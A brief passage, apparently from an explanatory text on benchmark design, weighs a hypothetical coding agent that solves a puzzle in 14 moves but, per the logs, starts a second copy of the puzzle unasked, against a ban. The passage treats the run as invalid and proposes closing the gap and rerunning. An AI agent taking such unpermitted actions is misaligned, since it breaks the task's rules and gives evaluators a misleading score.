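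Suppose the explorer is a coding agent that finishes in 14 moves, and the logs show that it started a second copy of the puzzle without anyone asking it to. The run broke the ban and no longer supports the claim, so the designers should throw it out. But the developer didn't plan the breach, and the designers' server allowed it, so the designers should close the gap, rerun the agent, and publish whatever it scores.
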